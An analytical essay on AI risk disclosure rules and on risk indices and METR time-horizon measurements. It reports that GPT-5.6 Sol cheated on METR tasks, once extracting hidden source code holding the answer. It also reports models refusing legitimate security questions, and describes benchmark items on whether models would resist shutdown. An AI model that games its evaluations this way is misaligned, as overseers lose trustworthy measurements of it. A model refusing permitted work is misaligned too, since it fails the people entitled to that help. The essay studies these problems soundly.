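The best course is to add structure to the form before anyone attaches a score to it. For each safety test, a company could enter the model's name, the date, the method, the result and the name of any outside auditor in separate fields, and state whether the practice is in place or only planned. Bogen and colleagues recommend several of these changes, including more quantitative measures and clear information about audits. Readers could then compare two companies on the question they care about without accepting someone else's weighting of the questions.

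The OECD publishes every report in full, so it cannot prevent a university or a ministry from scoring the reports and ranking them. It can decide whether to issue or endorse a ranking itself, and it has good reason not to while the answers are too uneven to support a fair comparison.

### Mandatory reports in Europe and California

The worry about driving away volunteers mostly disappears where the law requires a report. The EU and California both make the largest developers report on risk evaluation. The EU's duties come from the AI Act, and the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines, as Meta did, must show in another way that it complies with the Act. California's SB 53 imposes its reporting duties directly.

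| | Hiroshima framework | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports on risk | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Subject | The organisation, its models or both | Each model | Each new frontier model |
| Main reader | The public | The Commission's AI Office | The public |
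| Timing | Every year | By the model's release, with later updates | By the model's release |
| Sanction for false information | Removal from the OECD's list | Fines under the AI Act | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Both sets of rules tie the report to a particular model and its release, which removes much of the confusion about scope in the Hiroshima answers. Developers still have considerable freedom in how they describe a test, so a legal duty to report does not by itself make two companies' results comparable. The threat of a penalty does give readers more reason to believe the results.

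In Europe, a developer can give the AI Office confidential details, such as weaknesses in its security, that it could not safely publish. The Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so even governments with no power to demand one can read it, but developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

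### One report for several governments

Some company staff interviewed by Ema and colleagues hoped that links between the Hiroshima framework and national laws would spare them from reporting the same things repeatedly. A Hiroshima report doesn't currently remove that duplication. The OECD states that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with any other framework.

A developer can already reuse much of its work from one disclosure in another. If it tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can describe that test in full to the AI Office, publish a shorter account for California and link to that account from its Hiroshima report. A test for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs is harder to reuse. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, but the definition of catastrophic risk in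 California's SB 53 does not include it. That definition covers specified dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

The compute thresholds also differ, so a developer whose model falls between them may have to report to the AI Office but not to California.

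A common core with separate annexes is more realistic than a single document for every government, which would have to include everything that any of them required and leave out everything that any developer needed to keep secret. The core would be public and use the same fields and definitions everywhere, perhaps drawn from ISO/IEC 12792, to identify the model, the tests, the results and the outside evaluators. The EU's annex could hold confidential details and the assessment of manipulation, and California's could hold whatever its definition of catastrophic risk required. Each government would have to recognise the core in its own law but could keep its own thresholds and penalties. A country with no reporting law could still use the core when deciding which systems to buy.

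## Risk grades for models and companies

A disclosure form can show that a developer tested whether its model would help with cyberattacks, but a minister or buyer who reads it still has to judge how dangerous the model is. Two public indices offer that judgement as a grade. The Systemic Risk Index, which the group EuroSafeAI put online in September 2026, grades how models respond to harmful requests. The AI Safety Index, which a nonprofit publishes twice a year, grades how companies manage risk. Both cover the same nine companies, but their grades differ sharply for some of them.

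### How the Systemic Risk Index tests a model

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. A typical item is a request that a model should refuse, such as one for propaganda that turns people against feminist movements.

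Emmerson and colleagues gave the items to 18 models in three stages. They first used the published wording but left those results out of the final score because the models may have seen public test items in training. Next they paraphrased each item, switched it between formal and casual language, reframed it (for example, as "how would one do this?"), and asked the model after its answer whether it was sure.

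In the last stage, another model, Hermes 4 70B, generated a fictional workplace around each request, with background documents, a conversation history and instructions from an employer. Emmerson and colleagues instructed Hermes to leave out any rule about behaving ethically, because such a rule would give the tested model the answer.

The table shows six of the 18 models. Higher scores are safer.

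| Model | Published wording | Altered wording | Workplace scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 85.76 | 84.99 | 90.70 | 87.85 | 73.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 79.87 | 79.29 | 88.10 | 83.70 | 65.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 74.44 | 72.59 | 72.25 | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 79.39 | 78.53 | 66.16 | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.06 | 68.97 | 51.52 | 60.25 | 30.79 |
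| Mistral Small 4 | 47.65 | 51.14 | 38.47 | 44.81 | 16.22 |

The models differ much more in the scenarios than on the published questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 14 points apart on the published questions and 39 points apart in the scenarios. A regulator who relied on the published questions would have underestimated the difference between the two models.

### Average and worst-case scores

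The average in the table is the mean of the altered-wording and scenario results. For the worst-case score, Emmerson and colleagues take a model's lowest score among the altered versions of each item, then average these scores over all items.

Suppose a test has ten items, each in five versions, and a safe response earns 100 points and a harmful one 0. One model fails all five versions of the same two items. Another fails two items in each version, but a different two each time. Both average 80. The first model's worst-case score is also 80, because it is reliably safe on eight items. The second model's is 0, because someone could get a harmful response to every item by rephrasing it.

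Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B also have nearly equal averages, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower. Across the 18 models, the drop from average to worst case ranged from 14.8 to 36.6 points, which Emmerson and colleagues summarise as 14 to 37. No model moved more than two places in the ranking. Choosing between average and worst-case scores therefore matters little for ranking the models in this sample, but it matters a great deal for deciding which ones pass a threshold. If a government required a score of 70, thirteen models would pass on their averages, but only two, both from Anthropic, would pass on their worst cases.

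A worst-case score suits a risk such as weapons, where an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. An average score is closer to what an ordinary user sees. The worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each prompt the tester tries. A model that fails at random in 5 percent of its responses has an average score of 95, but its expected worst-case score is 77 with five versions and 60 with ten. A shared standard would have to fix the number of versions, because otherwise an institute that tested more thoroughly would rate the same model as more dangerous.

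Altering a test item can also change what it tests. A human rater, who did not know which results depended on the answer, compared 96 altered items with their originals and judged that 83 percent still tested the same harm. The figure was 67 percent for manipulation items, and half for those that Hermes had paraphrased or moved to another register. Manipulation often depends on tone, so changing the tone can change the request. The sample included only 24 manipulation items, so the true figure for manipulation could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 82 percent. An altered item that no longer tests the intended harm has a limited effect on an average, but it can determine a worst-case score by itself.

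### A weight for capability

A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack is more dangerous if it is good at programming. The index therefore lets users combine a model's safety score with its general capability:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Here s is the safety score, and c is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of general ability. The user sets the weight w between 0 and 1 with a slider. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only capability counts, and less capable models score higher.

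Claude Sonnet 5 has an average safety score of 87.85 and an assumed capability of 50, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has one of 72.42 and an assumed capability of 5.

| Weight w | s = 87.85, c = 50 | s = 72.42, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.0 | 74.4 |
| 0.5 | 66.3 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 95.0 |

The two scores are equal when

w = ln(87.85 ÷ 72.42) ÷ [ln(87.85 ÷ 72.42) + ln(95 ÷ 50)] ≈ 0.23.

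The first model leads below that weight and the second leads above it. With their worst-case scores of 73.09 and 35.83, the lead would change at a weight of about 0.53. A government could put either model first by choosing the weight and the aggregation method.

Nobody can measure the right value of w, because there is no data on how much harm comes from willingness and how much from ability. At w = 0.5, the formula gives the same score, 70.7, to a model with a capability of 50 that never gives a harmful response and a model with no capability that gives harmful responses half the time. It is reasonable to count capability as a risk even in a well-behaved model, since someone might steal it or get around its safeguards, but it is hard to believe that these two models are equally risky.

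The body that will act on the score should set w before it sees the results. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors has good reason to give capability a substantial weight. A hospital choosing an assistant wants a capable model and should keep w near 0. Developers shouldn't set w, because those with the most capable models gain from a low weight and those with small models gain from a high one. EuroSafeAI could help by publishing the weight at which each pair of neighbours in the ranking changes places, so readers could see which parts of the order depend on w.

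The method also depends on another organisation, because it takes c from the Artificial Analysis index, currently version 4.3. If a later version has harder tests, every model's c will fall and every score with w above 0 will rise, even if no model has changed. A regulator tracking risk over time would have to keep using the old version or calculate scores with both.

Unlike most rankings, the slider makes the choice visible. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it leaves out. Twelve agreed the dashboard makes clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small and the researchers did not test what the volunteers understood, so actual comprehension may be lower.

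### Graders from two of the rated companies

Many responses need a judgement about whether the model really helped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna make that judgement. These companies are also the two highest-rated in the index, and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro is one of the rated models.

To check the AI graders, Emmerson and colleagues had two people score a sample of 95 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, 0.78 between GPT-5.6 Luna and the human raters, and 0.79 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human raters, so the AI graders agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. On manipulation, the AI graders' agreement with the human raters fell to 0.66 and 0.71, while the two people's agreement with each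 other was 0.79.

These figures measure the graders' general competence, but they don't show whether a grader favours its own maker's models. They cover all the companies together, and a grader that was slightly generous to its maker's models would still agree with people most of the time. The two AI graders both scored 12,039 responses, enough for a direct test. Suppose Claude gave Anthropic's models 88 on average and OpenAI's 80, while GPT gave both 84. The 8-point difference would suggest that at least one grader favoured its maker. This test would miss a preference that both graders share, such as one for the polite, explained refusals that both companies train their models to give. Only human scores broken down by company could reveal a shared preference.

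Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, including 10 of the 15 about CBRN weapons. If that rate is typical, one company's model is the only grader for most of the responses about these weapons. A government could avoid both problems by using its own grader or one from a developer outside the ranking, and by checking a larger sample by hand. That would cost more, but the conflict of interest would be hard to defend in any ranking with legal consequences.

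### What the benchmarks cover

The index gives each of the four risks a quarter of the total, and within each risk the graded benchmarks count equally. Harmful manipulation has eleven benchmarks, so each contributes about 2 percent of the overall score, while loss of control has only one, which contributes 25 percent. That benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, for example on whether the model would like to gain power or avoid being shut down, and whether it would join other AI systems against the people in charge. A developer can train a model to give reassuring answers, and the answers are weak evidence of what the model would do with access to a company's computers.

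Several of the manipulation benchmarks measure something other than manipulation. One measures how strongly a model agrees with statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality. Another gives a model the same human-rights cases twice, with instructions to defend individual liberty the first time and state authority the second, and treats a wide gap between the answers as failure. Anthropic's models scored 75.4 on this second benchmark and xAI's scored 0.2. A model that argues whichever side its user assigns may be worrying in some settings, but in debate practice that is the expected behavior. Without this benchmark, Anthropic's lead over xAI on manipulation would fall from 18 points to 13.

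A model can also earn a better grade by refusing requests, including harmless ones. The dashboard includes a benchmark that tests whether models answer legitimate security questions. Mistral, which has the lowest grade for cyber offence, scored 98.8 on it, and Anthropic, which has the highest, scored 54.6. Emmerson and colleagues leave this benchmark out of the grade because it doesn't measure risk. That is correct for a risk grade, but it means a developer could raise its grade by making its model useless to the people who defend computer networks.

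These gaps partly reflect what researchers have chosen to build. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the Code of Practice tells developers to consider. Prandi and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the questions, after first checking it against 597 questions that experts had labelled. Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

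| Risk in the Code | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate coverage. Manipulation looks well covered because Prandi and colleagues count hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, as part of it, and treat most factual exam questions as tests of hallucination. Only 642 questions test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

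The last result applies only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests and did not examine the specialised, often confidential tests that developers commission from outside evaluators. Their study is therefore good evidence that a regulator can't judge systemic risk from the benchmarks companies most often advertise, but it leaves open whether suitable tests exist. The Systemic Risk Index does better on weapons and cyberattacks because its makers picked benchmarks for those risks, but the problem remains for loss of control.

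A benchmark on the right subject can still measure it badly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for evidence of construct validity.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
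| Rely at least partly on whatever data were convenient | 39.3% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned concepts that researchers disagree about, often in AI alignment benchmarks that measure qualities such as "harmlessness". When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.52, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The low figure for statistical tests is less open to dispute, because whether a paper reports them is a yes-or-no question.

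Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the phenomenon precisely, measure its parts separately and choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks. Scores also need estimates of uncertainty, as the Systemic Risk Index illustrates. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a worst-case score of 73.22 and Claude Sonnet 5 has 73.09. If every item counted equally and was simply right or wrong, the choice of items alone would give each score a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The index still ranks one model ahead of the other, and the published table gives no margin of error.

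### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade AI developers on conduct that tests of their models don't measure, such as whether they would delay a release, protect an employee who raised an alarm or admit a serious incident. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, mainly from AI. The summer 2026 edition is the fourth and has 37 indicators in six domains.

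| Domain | Indicators | Typical subjects | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, safeguards, who decides | B− |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans to control systems that match or exceed people | D+ |
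| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, incident reports | B+ |

The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then studied the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than the others. Within a domain, each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

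The Institute converted the letters into numbers on the American scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Small differences in score can become misleading differences in grade. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the value of a C+, and the Institute's report gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

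The experts' comments include findings that no benchmark would provide and that a government could act on without accepting the grades. No company had put the flagship model under review through a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without the model's help. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished their work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

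### Weaknesses of expert grades

The main weakness is that the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can tell how far the experts agreed. An average of C could come from two Cs or from a B and a D. The Institute does report that experts diverged on the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some found little to evaluate and others gave credit for the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Publishing the grades without the experts' names would protect them and let readers calculate their agreement, as they can for the transparency index.

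A different panel might also produce different grades. The Future of Life Institute chose the experts, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgements. One of them, David Krueger, launched a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the institute quotes him as calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". A company with a low grade could reasonably complain that the panel has made up its mind about existential risk, which researchers disagree about. Such a bias would explain why all the grades are low better than it would explain the ranking. Judging by the published figures, all nine companies would keep their places if the Existential Safety domain were removed, except perhaps Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 apart.

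Some indicators would make the index difficult for governments to adopt. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. Another records whether a company has submitted a Hiroshima report, which Chinese developers are not eligible to do. An expert can ignore such an indicator, but readers can't see whether anyone did. The Institute gives the panel an explanation of Chinese law to make the comparison fairer, but its findings attribute the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the rules that apply to them. The Chinese and US governments would probably disagree about whether a company deserves credit for obeying a strict law.

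The Institute can't verify what companies report and admits it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. As with the transparency index, part of that gap may come from missing evidence rather than worse practice.

Comparisons over time are easier than with the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since that edition and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But for the first time xAI did not answer the survey, and the Institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents. Some of xAI's fall may come from the missing answers and the new indicators.

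### How far the rankings agree

The nine companies' scores can be compared with those from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts how many of 100 items a company discloses. The index did not score Z.ai. Alibaba's score of 26 is calculated from DeepSeek's score of 32 and the two companies' average of 29.

| Company | Systemic Risk Index, worst case | AI Safety Index | Transparency index, 2025 |
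|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 2.28 | 35 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 0.65 | 14 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 0.88 | – |
| Google | 50.9 | 2.01 | 41 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 0.87 | 26 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 1.32 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 0.33 | 18 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For n companies, with d the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is

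ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)].

Between the Systemic Risk Index and the AI Safety Index, xAI differs by four places, Meta by three, Google by two and Z.ai by one, and the other five companies have the same rank in both. The squares add up to 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.75.

The next table uses only the eight companies that appear in all three indices, so that the figures are comparable.

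| Pair of indices | Eight companies | Without xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Risk and AI Safety | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| AI Safety and transparency | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Systemic Risk and transparency | 0.50 | 0.82 |

With so few companies, a correlation of 0.50 is weak evidence of any relationship, because two unrelated rankings would be at least that similar about one time in nine. One company, xAI, causes most of the disagreement. Its models refuse harmful requests more consistently than Google's or Meta's, according to the Systemic Risk Index, but the company discloses very little and the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

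The contrast is sharpest in the AI Safety Index's Current Harms domain, which is the closest in subject to the Systemic Risk Index because it includes safety benchmark results. xAI got an F there, and the experts cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children and had "undressed" people in photographs. xAI got a C+ on the Systemic Risk Index, which tests text responses under four headings, none of which covers such images. Both grades can be correct, and a buyer would need both to learn of a harm that had already happened and to know that xAI's models resist requests for cyberattacks better than most.

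These rankings can disagree without one of them being wrong, because they measure different things and cover different models and dates. For example, the Systemic Risk Index bases Meta's grade on Llama 4 Maverick and a small model from 2024, while the experts judged the whole company in June 2026.

Agreement between rankings is just as easy to overinterpret. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two conditions that psychologists use. Measures of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). The rankings can't properly test either condition because no two of the three indices are designed to measure the same construct. The AI Safety Index and the transparency index may correlate highly largely because companies earn credit on both for publishing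 documents and answering questions. A company with a large policy staff could do well on both without being any safer.

Regulators could learn more by comparing the grades with later events or with independent tests of the same risk. A government institute could write its own confidential test items on cyber offence, run them on the 18 models and check whether the results rank the models in the same order as the Systemic Risk Index. For the AI Safety Index, it could record over the next two years which companies kept their published commitments and how many serious incidents each had relative to its number of users. Nine companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion from one comparison, so the institute would have to repeat it with each edition.

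## The length of task a model can complete

The Systemic Risk Index takes its measure of capability from a collection of tests, whose scores mean little to anyone who doesn't know the questions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, expresses capability in hours of human work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the time a model can work alone.

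### From timed tasks to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run thirty times faster takes 8 hours.

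METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

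p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β].

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so each doubling of length has the same effect on the odds. That is what it means to fit the curve against the logarithm of task length. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same two numbers:

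80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the original tasks, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The slope is therefore

β = ln 4 ÷ ln(289 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.58.

With this slope, the odds of failure rise by half each time the task doubles in length.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
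| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a horizon of almost five hours still fails some tasks that take a person a minute. By the same formula, its 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

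A regulator who wants early warning of misuse should look at the 50 percent horizon, because an attacker can try again and may need only one success. Retrying helps less, however, than it would if every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, in which case three attempts would be enough 87.5 percent of the time. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that included the model's horizon. It always passed about a third of them, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so no number of attempts would get it much past two-thirds of the tasks.

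The 80 percent horizon is more useful to a hospital or power company deciding what it can let a system do alone, though most such work needs far more than 80 percent reliability. The choice between the 50 and 80 percent horizons hardly matters for tracking progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days.

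### Hours as a common unit

METR can calculate a horizon for any system that can attempt the tasks, whether it is dense, sparse or a combination of several models. The scale also runs from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours today, while most benchmarks can only distinguish between models of similar ability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls the time a task takes a human a "common currency" for very different tasks. Length predicts difficulty well on METR's tasks. In the original study, the logarithm of length accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in average success.

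How long a task takes depends on who does it, though. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the times of failed attempts don't count. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers and on contrived tasks.

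Data from real work give this objection some support. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 73 percent of three-hour tasks if its success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats such gaps as evidence that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do.

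The difference between contractors and insiders could explain much of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a task that takes them three hours may take a contractor 15 or more, and the same model should complete tasks that long only about half the time. But a fixed ratio between insider and contractor hours can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

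The tasks are also almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are relevant to two of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, cyber offence and loss of control, but hardly at all to the other two, weapons and manipulation. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

In some fields, task length is a poor measure of what a model can do, because the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether the model will succeed. METR found this for questions about videos. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the odds of failure rise by less than 28 percent each time task length doubles. A shared standard would need a similar test before anyone reported the length of legal or medical tasks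 a model can complete.

### How much the analysis changes the number

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR published both sets of results, providing the overlap between versions that the Foundation Model Transparency Index lacks.

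The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR (2026) compared such estimates with measured times on other tasks and concluded in March that about 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could take 4 hours.

That month METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The slope in the worked example is probably a little too shallow for the same reason.

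METR then examined other choices an analyst could reasonably make. The table shows their effects on recent models. The row on public tasks is for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that analysis.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks of the same general kind | Often from half to double | Not given separately |
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
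| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower | Usually lower |
| Correcting for errors in human times | About 30% lower, but possibly 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, but possibly 0 to 50% |

Most of these changes leave the result inside METR's published interval, but only because the interval is so wide. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

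METR's method would also, in principle, let a developer raise its model's horizon by making the model worse at easy tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and because no tasks are long enough to fix the far end of the curve, a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a greater task length.

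A standard could largely prevent this by using one slope for all models. METR found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks best.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the assumed constant slope with a flexible curve. Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, their version predicted unseen results better than METR's single-slope version on all twelve measures they tried. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't show that capability is growing at a constant rate.

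Their study is also evidence that outsiders can check METR's calculations, though outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because METR keeps about 85 percent of the tasks private.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

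| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

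If a law imposed duties above 40 hours, the model would be exempt under the first rule and covered under the other two. Setting the rule in advance would settle the legal question, but each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as success credits a model for something other than the skill the task describes. Counting it as failure may understate what a model could do honestly, and it would let a company stay below a threshold with a model that cheats a lot. Two institutes would also have to agree on which attempts involved cheating, and METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

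METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

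### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. Once a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, horizons of 20 and 200 hours fit the results almost equally well. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

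Longer tasks are expensive to make. If METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each and four people to attempt each one, it would have to pay for 4,800 hours of work, almost twice the human time in the original study. At the doubling times METR measured in January (89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023), the best models would go from a 16-hour horizon to a 40-hour one in four to six months.

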